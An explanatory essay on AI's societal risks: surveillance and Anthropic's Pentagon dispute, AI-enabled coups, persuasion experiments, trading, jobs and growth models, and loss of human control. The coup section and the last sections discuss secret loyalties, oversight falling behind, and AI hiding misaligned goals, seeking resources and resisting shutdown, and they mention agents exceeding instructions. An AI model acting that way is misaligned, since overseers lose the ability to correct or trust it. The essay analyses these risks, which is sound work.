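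Governments can buy much of this material. In March 2026, Bang and Gallagher reported in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance* that US agencies, including the Defense Department, had bought browsing and location data from brokers. Officials say such data helps them find terrorists and foreign spies. Critics say it also lets agencies learn a great deal about Americans without a warrant. Language models add to the worry because they can combine scattered records into a picture of one person's life and infer things that no single record states, such as political leanings.

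Anthropic reportedly let the National Security Agency use its technology on classified material collected under foreign intelligence law, but objected to letting it analyze commercial bulk data on Americans. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic opposed mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The word "lawful" did little to limit such surveillance, which Amodei argued was legal only because the law hadn't caught up with AI.

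President Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk, a label that keeps its products out of military contracts. Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later.

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, and won in one and lost in the other. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing it. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a Pentagon exclusion order issued under a second law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary" and the second covers "any person", so the appeals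 court didn't need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. The court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported on November 13 that Anthropic had challenged the decision.

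Both cases were about how the Pentagon may treat a supplier, and neither settled what it may do with data on Americans. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, welcomed the August ruling on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. But he complained that Congress had set no safeguards, which left Americans' privacy to closed-door negotiations between the military and AI companies. A company's refusal is a weak safeguard because the government can go to a rival. In March, Senator Ron Wyden wrote to Anthropic and three competitors to ask whether they forbid government customers from analyzing this kind of data.

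The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, but Amodei thinks it probably wouldn't stop the government from recording every conversation held in public. Until recently nobody could have sorted through that many recordings, so lawmakers and courts had little reason to address them. He wants new legislation, or perhaps a constitutional amendment.

A company also can't easily control what its customers do. The Decoder points out that the US immigration agency uses Palantir software to track down migrants, and that Palantir is one of the partners through which Claude runs on classified networks. This illustrates how a model sold for defense against foreign governments can end up close to domestic policing, though it doesn't show that the agency uses Claude, and The Decoder doesn't consider it a breach of Amodei's rules.

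### How few people a coup would need

The Stasi's staff and informants could refuse orders, leak secrets or stop turning up. A ruler who needs fewer people faces less of this risk. Amodei argues that the need to find people who will carry out orders limits today's dictatorships, and that AI would remove this limit.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed the idea in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Everyone who has seized power so far has needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate. If AI could do their jobs, a head of state or the head of an AI company could seize power with the help of very few people. They might openly build systems that obey only them, train a secret loyalty into systems that the army then adopts, or keep the most capable systems for their own use.

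This only works if AI can do the jobs, and it can't yet. Present agents struggle with long office tasks, and Amodei himself says the drones in Ukraine are not fully autonomous. But AI may eventually be able to do these jobs, and some of the work, such as finding the opposition, requires only reading.

The weakest premise of the coup scenario is that the AI would stay obedient. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter objects that the plotters would have to trust their AI to take over a country and then hand the power back. They would also have trouble using people to keep the AI in check, since the point of the plan is to do without them. The agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026 give plotters some reason to worry about this.

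The objection gives an ambitious general good reason to hesitate, but it isn't very comforting for anyone else. A coup that fails this way could leave the AI in charge, and the commenter concludes that such attempts would mainly reduce the chance that nobody takes over. Plotters can also be wrong about whether they can trust their tools.

Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people will have a "finger on the button". A country could therefore keep much of the old protection by requiring many people to approve the use of a drone army, even if none of them flies one. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive might help oversee such systems.

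### AI against champion debaters

A government or campaign that knows what people think may also want to change their minds. The best evidence on how well AI does this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It included four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

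In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with either an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The effect of persuasion is how much further the ratings of participants who talked to a persuader moved than those of the control group.

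Hackenburg and colleagues picked some of the human persuaders through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
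|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, the debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement of about one point could have been due to chance. Across the first two experiments, no individual human did better than the AI's average. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

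The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up. A system that had read everything would never run out of material, but these results suggest it would gain little by sticking to the facts.

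In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers' company had raised money for the charity for seven years.

Most of these effects wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, though nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would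 have a larger one.

None of the experiments measured votes. The participants were paid to spend 14 minutes reading a stranger's messages, which few voters would do for a campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues note that influence on the public may depend more on how many people a message reaches than on how persuasive it is. A friend or a doctor might be more persuasive than the AI because the reader already trusts them, and the results may not apply to speech. People may eventually learn to ignore AI's arguments, but so far labeling a message as AI-generated hasn't made it less persuasive.

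Amodei worries about an AI that knows a person for years and uses that knowledge to shape all their opinions. He thinks much more powerful models could "essentially" brainwash many or most people. The September results neither support nor refute this, because the experiments tested a single short conversation with a system that knew almost nothing about the person.

### Trading on headlines

Traders have long paid to get the news early, and a language model can read a headline and decide whether it is good or bad for a company in about a second. Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang tested this in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023), using headlines published after the models' training data ended. GPT-4's ratings closely matched the market's first reaction, but that reaction was over too quickly for anyone to trade on them. The ratings also predicted some of the slower movement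 that followed, mainly for small companies and bad news.

Those trades are expensive because small companies' shares cost more to buy and sell, and profiting from bad news usually means borrowing shares to sell them. A strategy that replaces its whole portfolio every day at a cost of 0.1% would lose more than a fifth of its money to costs over a year of 250 trading days. Lopez-Lira and Tang also found that the returns shrank as more people used language models.

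More recent results aren't obviously better for traders. On Zhang and Stadie's 2026 stock questions, the models were right only half the time even without false articles, about the same as guessing.

An old result in economics explains why the profits should shrink but not vanish. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices can't reflect all available information if it costs something to gather. If they did, anyone could learn the information for free by looking at the price, so nobody would pay to do research, and the information would never get into the price. So prices have to stay wrong by enough to repay the people who do the research.

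In their model, traders can either pay a cost *c* to learn something about a share's future value or just look at its price. As long as some do each, both groups must be equally well off, which requires

(variance of the share's value, knowing only the price) / (variance, knowing the information) = *e*^(2*ac*)

where *a* measures how much traders dislike risk. If *ac* is 0.05, traders who know only the price face about 10.5% more variance than those who paid. If AI makes reading ten times cheaper, the difference falls to about 1%. When information gets cheap enough, everyone buys it, and prices are then off only because some people trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash.

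If AI can read the news at almost no cost, trading on public news should earn almost nothing, while prices should become more accurate for everyone. Traders would instead compete on speed and on facts that aren't in the news. Such facts probably explain why the prediction market forecast album sales better than Tao and colleagues' models.

This assumes that the traders' mistakes are mostly independent. If the traders all use the same model, they will misread the same article in the same way. By the formula for related reports, a thousand traders whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 count as just over one independent reader. Using different models may not help much, since all four models that Tao and colleagues tested made the same mistake about Norway's interest rates.

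A forged story would be more dangerous in such a market because it could move thousands of accounts at once. Someone who noticed the forgery could make money by trading against them, which gives people a reason to keep doing their own research. This is Grossman and Stiglitz's argument again, and here the profit comes from the shared error. But the correction would come only after some people had sold at the wrong price, and a trader who bets against the crowd too early can run out of money before the price corrects.

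### Everyone with access, or whoever is first

If everyone gets equally good AI at the same time, its benefits in the stock market mostly cancel out. Whoever gets it first can make a lot of money, but only until others catch up.

Similarly, two campaigns using the same AI to persuade people would largely offset each other. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the company supplying both could still gain, for example by deciding which positions its model will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with rich ones. Which effect is larger depends on how many companies sell models of this quality.

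Amodei fears that the first country to build very powerful AI could use it to build the next generation, and so pull further ahead. He says defending against AI-run drones, hacking and propaganda will require comparably powerful AI. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues by contrast that abilities like those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos will soon spread to competitors and eventually to anyone who can download a model. Small groups could then attack important computer systems with much less expertise.

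Making the models widely available does less to balance power in surveillance. A dissident with the same model as the secret police still doesn't have the country's phone records and can't arrest anyone. Amodei also argues that even if several countries had equally good AI and none could conquer the others, each could still use it against its own population.

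## The effect on work and economic growth

An AI that could follow a whole country's conversations for the police could also do a lot of ordinary office work. Earlier machines took over many jobs, but people found new ones and real wages rose. General AI could be different because it would do every kind of mental work, so displaced workers would have no unaffected field to move into.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made this argument in an August 2026 essay. According to The Free Press Journal's *Bill Gates Warns 'AI Transition Will Be One Of History's Most Turbulent*, he contrasts AI with the move from farms to offices, which took generations and created new work that needed human judgment. He says AI can replace that judgment in fields from law and medicine to manufacturing, and he expects this to take about a decade. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also said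 AI would spread so widely that no industry would have much room for people who lost their jobs in another.

### Testing the argument

The argument holds only if AI can do new jobs as well as old ones. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) argues that new jobs only combine old mental tasks in new ways. Prompt engineering, for example, didn't exist before chatbots, but it consists of deciding what you want, writing a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again. An AI that could do all of these tasks could do the new job as soon as the job appeared. Present systems can't do everything (GPT-6 Astra has trouble with long office tasks), so this premise is about future AI.

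AI would also have to be cheap and plentiful, because without enough machines, employers would still need people for work that AI could do. In Korinek and Suh's model, everyone still has a job after AI can do everything, but people earn only what a machine would cost for the same work. Strictly speaking, the argument implies low wages. Unemployment would follow if people refused those wages, if the law set a higher minimum, or if changing jobs took a long time.

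AI might not take over some kinds of work. Language models can't lay bricks, though Gates expects robots to eventually put similar pressure on construction and hospitality. People may also want a human priest or judge even if a machine could do the job. Korinek and Suh call such roles "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing after full automation became technically possible.

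The effect on workers also depends on how fast the change happens. A change that takes generations mostly affects which careers young people choose, but one that takes a decade also disrupts the careers of people already working.

### How slow tasks limit growth

Suppose AI makes 80% of working time ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. Work that used to take an hour now takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 hours, so output per hour is

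1 / 0.28 ≈ 3.6

times as high as before. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, output per hour would be only five times as high. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to a whole economy. The slow tasks, which used to take up 20% of working time, now take up 71% of it.

The calculation assumes that the economy needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions. If the fast work could fully substitute for the slow work, output could be up to 8.2 times as high (0.8 × 10 + 0.2). In medicine the lower figure seems closer to the truth, because a company can't replace a clinical trial by designing more drugs.

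Output 3.6 times as high after 20 years would still mean growth of about 6.6% a year, compared with about 2% in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario. Growth would then slow unless AI also took over the remaining tasks. Meanwhile, those tasks would provide work for displaced workers, although it would take time for an unemployed accountant, for example, to retrain as a nurse.

### Korinek and Suh's wage scenarios

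Korinek and Suh's model shows when automation raises wages and when it lowers them. Producing anything requires many tasks that can't easily replace one another. Machines or people can do the automated tasks, and only people can do the rest. With one unit of labor and the settings Korinek and Suh use, output is

*Y* = 0.5 / (Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²)

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do and *K* is the amount of capital, such as machines and buildings. The formula applies until Φ reaches *K*/(*K* + 1). After that, the remaining human tasks no longer need everybody, so some people have to compete with machines, and the wage settles at 0.5, which is what a unit of capital earns.

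Their simulations start with Φ = 0.608 and *K* = 4.6. Output is then 2.14 and the wage, which is what a little more labor would add to output, is 1.40. Workers receive 66% of output. If AI suddenly raises Φ to about 0.82 before anyone has built more machines, output rises to 2.80, but the wage falls to 0.50 and workers' share to 18%. The model measures wages in goods, so cheaper goods wouldn't make up for this fall. If capital doubles at the same time as Φ rises, the wage is 1.44, slightly higher than at the start. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

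They simulated four scenarios. The two that reach general AI use the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that it might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Automation | Growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | About 2% a year | Rise roughly in step with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
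| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large burst, then slow progress on harder tasks | Continues as capital builds up | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages can collapse even without general AI. In the last scenario, the supply of harder tasks never runs out, so there are always some that only people can do, and the long-run result depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. Faster automation helps workers up to a point and then hurts them. With the same settings, wages eventually grow by 2% a year if AI takes over 1% of the remaining tasks annually. Their growth peaks at 18% a year when AI takes over 9% annually and drops to 6% when it takes over 15%, and wages collapse when it takes over more than 18%. The exact figures are only illustrations of this pattern, and they assume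 capital is productive enough to sustain growth that no large economy has kept up for long.

The model also has a single representative household that owns all the capital. When its wages fall, it gets the money back as income from machines, whereas a real worker with no savings would be poorer.

### Rapid growth from automated research

In those scenarios, growth comes only from automation and investment. Korinek and Suh also consider AI that does research, including research on AI itself. Better technology makes people and machines more productive, so wages could rise even after full automation. Growth could also feed on itself, because higher output pays for more machines, which do more research, which raises output again. In a simplified version of their model, growth keeps accelerating once

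Γ > (1 − Φ)(1 − θ)

where Γ is the automated share of research tasks and θ measures how much past discoveries help with new ones. If θ is 0 and machines can do 60% of production tasks, automating just over 40% of research is enough. If θ is −2, meaning that discoveries get much harder as knowledge accumulates, growth can't take off in this way until machines can do more than two-thirds of production.

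Taken literally, the equations make output infinite within a finite time, which is impossible. This version also assumes that tasks can replace one another more easily than in the wage scenarios, so enough machines can make up for a shortage of human work. The two accounts of growth differ mainly in this assumption. Research could speed up enormously if simulations can replace most laboratory work and clinical trials. Otherwise, slow experiments will limit how fast it can go.

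Land, minerals and energy could also limit growth. Korinek and Suh added to their business-as-usual scenario a fixed resource whose owners receive 10% of output. Wages then peaked after about 10 years, and after 25 years labor was no longer scarce, even though some tasks still needed people. Tasks that only people can do hold back growth but support wages, whereas a shortage of minerals reduces both because it limits how many machines people can build.

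### Young workers in the United States

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence on jobs, using payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers a month, up to June 2026. It divides occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while employment in the other three grew by about 10%. Employment of these young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers have no comparable gap.

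Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and even the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%. Young workers fell behind mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The decline was greatest in jobs where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. In KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026), Brynjolfsson argues that language models learn from written material, which is also where new graduates get most of their knowledge, while senior workers know more things that nobody has written down.

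The study doesn't claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed jobs had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap also shrinks after adjusting for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the payroll records than in national surveys.

### The remote-work explanation

Jobs that AI can do are often jobs that people can do from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between rankings of occupations by exposure to AI and by exposure to remote work. Remote work could hurt beginners because they are harder to supervise and teach from a distance, so firms are more likely to hire someone experienced.

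Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Considered separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the analysis included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had actually advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors later.

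The timing favors this explanation, at least for the start of the decline. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began falling in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. Its title also suggests that remote work and AI may be connected causes, since a junior's job is easier to hand to software once an office has turned it into written requests and files.

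AI may still explain some of the later decline. The shift to remote work was largely over by 2022, but the gap in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data was still growing in 2026, and it persists when they allow for remote work. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, before the most capable agents appeared. They also compare junior hiring only with senior hiring, so they could miss a fall in both. Remote work probably explains much of the early decline, and neither study settles how much AI has added to it since.

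### Do displaced graduates find other work?

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026. If AI were closing off every field at once, graduates who couldn't get jobs in software or marketing would have become unemployed. Fairlie and Wu used a national survey to compare June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years, because unemployment in this group is nearly two points higher in summer. They also found no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added almost two points to the rate but didn't change the result.

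This is compatible with the payroll study. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and became a sales manager is missing from the count of young programmers but isn't unemployed. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* also found that unemployment had risen over three years for young workers with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in AI-exposed jobs. So far, this looks more like ordinary automation, which makes some jobs harder to get while leaving others open.

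Results from other countries are mixed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that Germany's ifo Institute found that the number of people aged 20 to 24 working full-time in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen 14% since 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Total employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 1.8%. But a smaller generation or longer training could also reduce the number of young workers. Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on workers aged 15 to 29 across the EU. It grouped occupations by how much people use AI in them, while ifo grouped them by what AI could do.

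*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but that total employment at firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. In Canada, by contrast, the hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell less in jobs where AI was most likely to replace people (from 3.2% to 3%) than in jobs with low exposure to AI (from 4% to 3.3%), according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

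### Heavy use, small savings

Many people use AI at work without saving much time. IT之家's *澳大利亚央行研究*, a Chinese report on an Australian central bank study, also describes a Danish study of 25,000 workers. Although 64% used AI, it saved only 2.8% of working time on average, and the researchers found no measurable change in pay or hours. If workers spent all of the saved time on more work, output would rise by about 2.9%. Employers would hardly notice this increase, which is a tiny fraction of the gain in the 80% example.

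The Danish data date from about two years after ChatGPT's release, when most workers were using chatbots and not agents. Anthropic's experience may be a better sign of what is coming. IT之家 reports that the share of junior employees among Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% to 9% after the start of 2025. By August 2026, the company's agents had spent six times as many hours on tasks as its staff had. But a firm that builds AI is likely to find more uses for it than most, as Anthropic acknowledges. An hour of an agent's work also isn't necessarily as useful as an hour of a person's, because an agent can spend hours on work that someone then has to throw away.

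Even a small average saving could matter for beginners. Senior workers usually start as juniors, so firms that stop training juniors could run short of experienced people later. Ending that training would be a serious mistake if AI could not replace senior workers too.

### Cheaper expertise and who benefits

AI that reduces experts' income can also save everyone else money. Gates gives the example of a farmer who could never afford an agronomist but could ask an AI about seeds, soil and the weather. He notes that nearly 2,000 American hospitals already use AI to help with diagnosis, and he thinks it could also support teachers and help people enroll in health insurance and food assistance. His foundation plans to use AI to speed up work on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. These are mostly hopes, and the hospital figure measures use of the tools rather than whether patients are healthier.

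Faster science could be an even larger benefit, since a new treatment can help people for generations. AI can already prove difficult theorems, which takes no laboratory. Medicine will advance more slowly because researchers have to test drugs on people, but finding better drugs to test would still be valuable.

Whether most people end up better off depends on who receives the income. In Mint, the economist Kaushik Basu writes that general AI could bring an unprecedented rise in living standards, but warns that it could also sharply reduce the demand for labor, leading to unemployment and conflict. Both could happen together. In the earlier example, output rose by 31%, but the wage fell by 64%, so people who lived on their wages could buy much less.

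Governments would struggle to correct this because they raise much of their money by taxing wages. Gates proposes taxing robots and tokens, the units of text that language models process. Hindustan Times' *Three Takeaways From Bill Gates’s 5,784-Word Warning on AI* reports that he would use the money to replace lost income tax and support people whose jobs disappear. The taxes would also slow automation by making it more expensive. Gates would reserve some jobs for people too, although Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) raises the question of who would choose them.

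Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation on the way to general AI could benefit workers significantly, but that society would give up a growing share of its output. A tax on every token would also raise the price the farmer pays for advice.

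## Loss of human control, sudden or gradual

Taxing AI or reserving some jobs for people would work only if governments could enforce the rules. They might be unable to enforce them after a loss of control, which is when people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that affect them. Some writers expect this to happen suddenly, with AI systems outwitting their developers over months. Others expect people to give up control gradually to systems that mostly follow their instructions.

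The argument that people could lose control of AI suddenly has four premises: AI automates AI research and so improves quickly; human oversight doesn't keep up; the AI's goals differ from the ones its developers intended; and those goals, like most goals, give it reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.

### An intelligence explosion

An AI that could do the work of AI researchers could help build a better AI, which would do that work even faster. If each round of improvement came more quickly than the last, the result would be an intelligence explosion.

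Suppose that every doubling of AI's ability makes research *r* times as fast, but that the next doubling takes *d* times as much work, because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Then

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × *d*/*r*

If *r* is 1.5 and *d* is 1.2, and the first doubling takes 12 months, then the next three take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take about four and a half years, compared with ten years at a constant pace. If *d* is 1.6 instead, the first three doublings take 12, 12.8 and 13.7 months, so progress slows even though AI speeds up the research more and more.

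Sceptics doubt that *r* would be so high, because research also needs experiments, which take chips and time. By Amdahl's law, the experiments would limit the speed of the whole project however fast AI wrote the code. Believers reply that better AI would also choose better experiments and so need fewer of them. Even if the explosion lasted only a few years, it could take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

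### Why a capable AI might resist control

People oversee AI by testing it before release, reading its output and watching what it does. A team that can review a week's research in a week will fall behind if AI does a year's research in that time. Developers could use other AI systems as reviewers, and checking work is often easier than doing it. But this helps only if the reviewers are reliable, and developers would have to establish that without being able to fully check them either.

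The premise about goals rests on how developers train AI. They reward behavior they can measure, and quite different goals can produce the same behavior during training. A model might give honest answers because training made it honest, or because it learned to be honest only about what testers can check. Language models already understand what people mean, and better ones will understand it better, which is a common objection to the premise. But a swindler can understand honesty without being honest, and the hard part is getting a system to act on what it understands when nobody is checking.

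Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so they are often called instrumental goals. An agent that keeps an importer's warehouses full has a reason to avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct, because the warehouses may go empty if someone switches it off.

This reasoning applies best to a system with an open-ended goal and a long time to pursue it. An agent that books one ship and stops has little use for power, and developers could try to make every goal include accepting shutdown. However, companies want agents that run for months, and some jobs, such as keeping warehouses full, never end. Even a short task can lead an agent to grab resources, as OpenAI found in July 2026.

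### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known story in which all four premises come true. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is racing a Chinese rival and focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. OpenBrain's first such model greatly helps its researchers, but its safety team can't tell whether the model is honest or has only learned to look honest in tests. During 2027, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence.

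The story then splits into a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, reports that in one ending AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centers. Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that vague predictions are more likely to come true, but that a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to examine. He and his co-authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

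The detail did make the scenario possible to grade. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on a well-known programming test would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. Most of the descriptive predictions were on pace, though the leading American companies were at most about two months apart, rather than the three to nine months in the scenario.

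The authors graded the predictions themselves, and the result depends on how the grades are averaged. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but nearly half concern computing power, so the authors preferred to average by category. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from its publication to the start of 2027 become 32, which would move the rapid phase to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

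The authors' forecasts have shifted back and forth considerably since then. Antena 3 reported in January that the authors expected autonomous AI programming in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. A few months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November the authors moved their forecasts earlier again, this time because of an estimate of the speed of AI research.

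### How much AI has sped up AI research

METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which matches 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. They calculate that this puts progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

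All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

That is a large change to base on one rough estimate. METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. With the same 80% share, the speed-up due to AI could be from 1.2 to 2.4 times. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and warned of possible modeling errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

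An explosion requires the speed-up to keep growing faster than the research gets harder, so a single measurement, even an exact figure of 1.7, can't show that one has begun. If the speed-up stayed at 1.7, each year's worth of progress would take about seven months.

The companies' own figures have similar limits. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff, the median answer was that AI had doubled their coding speed. The AI Futures Project inferred that AI research as a whole had sped up by much less, because experiments still have to wait for computing power. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them, so METR ran a randomized trial of early-2025 tools. Experienced programmers took longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI.

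Today's agents are far better than those tools. OpenAI's agents finished a much larger share of the company's research tasks without help in October 2026 than in March. But people still chose the tasks, and models have done badly when asked to design new tests for AI. Choosing what to investigate may be among the last parts of research that AI takes over, and until it does, human judgment will limit the speed of the loop.

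### Alexandr Wang's warning

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks the remaining obstacles are small. On November 22, 2026, he wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people's choices over the next year would matter greatly. Three days earlier, Croxton (2026) had reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

Wang's main evidence was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had been open for 167 years. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked on the proof with the company's model Claude, announced it on November 20. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* says the proof has passed several important computer checks, and that independent mathematicians told Scientific American it was almost certainly valid. Wang argued that AI research is much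 less demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis, so AI will probably automate that research and go on to improve itself.

The comparison leaves out the experiments that make research slow. Software can check a proof line by line, but an idea for a better AI has to be tested by experiment. Wang partly concedes this in the passages quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, where he lists the remaining gaps as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". Sceptics expect the need for experimentation to hold back an intelligence explosion.

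If the loop takes off, Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of it. He rejects what he considers a common view in the industry, that superintelligence is inevitable and the only question is how to make it safe. He wants companies to leave the "default path" and refuse a "handover" of society to AI.

Common Dreams collected some of the responses. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that there was no risk of superintelligence and that the danger came from "technofascists" who control the technology. The statistician Will Fithian agreed with much of Wang's essay but noted that it didn't commit Meta to slowing down or ask governments to step in. He would stop training new frontier models at once and negotiate an international agreement with China.

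Wang added the next day that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months over safety. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called on all laboratories to use most of their computing power for customers rather than self-improvement. That would slow the loop if every laboratory did it, but a company close to automating its research would have the most to gain by refusing.

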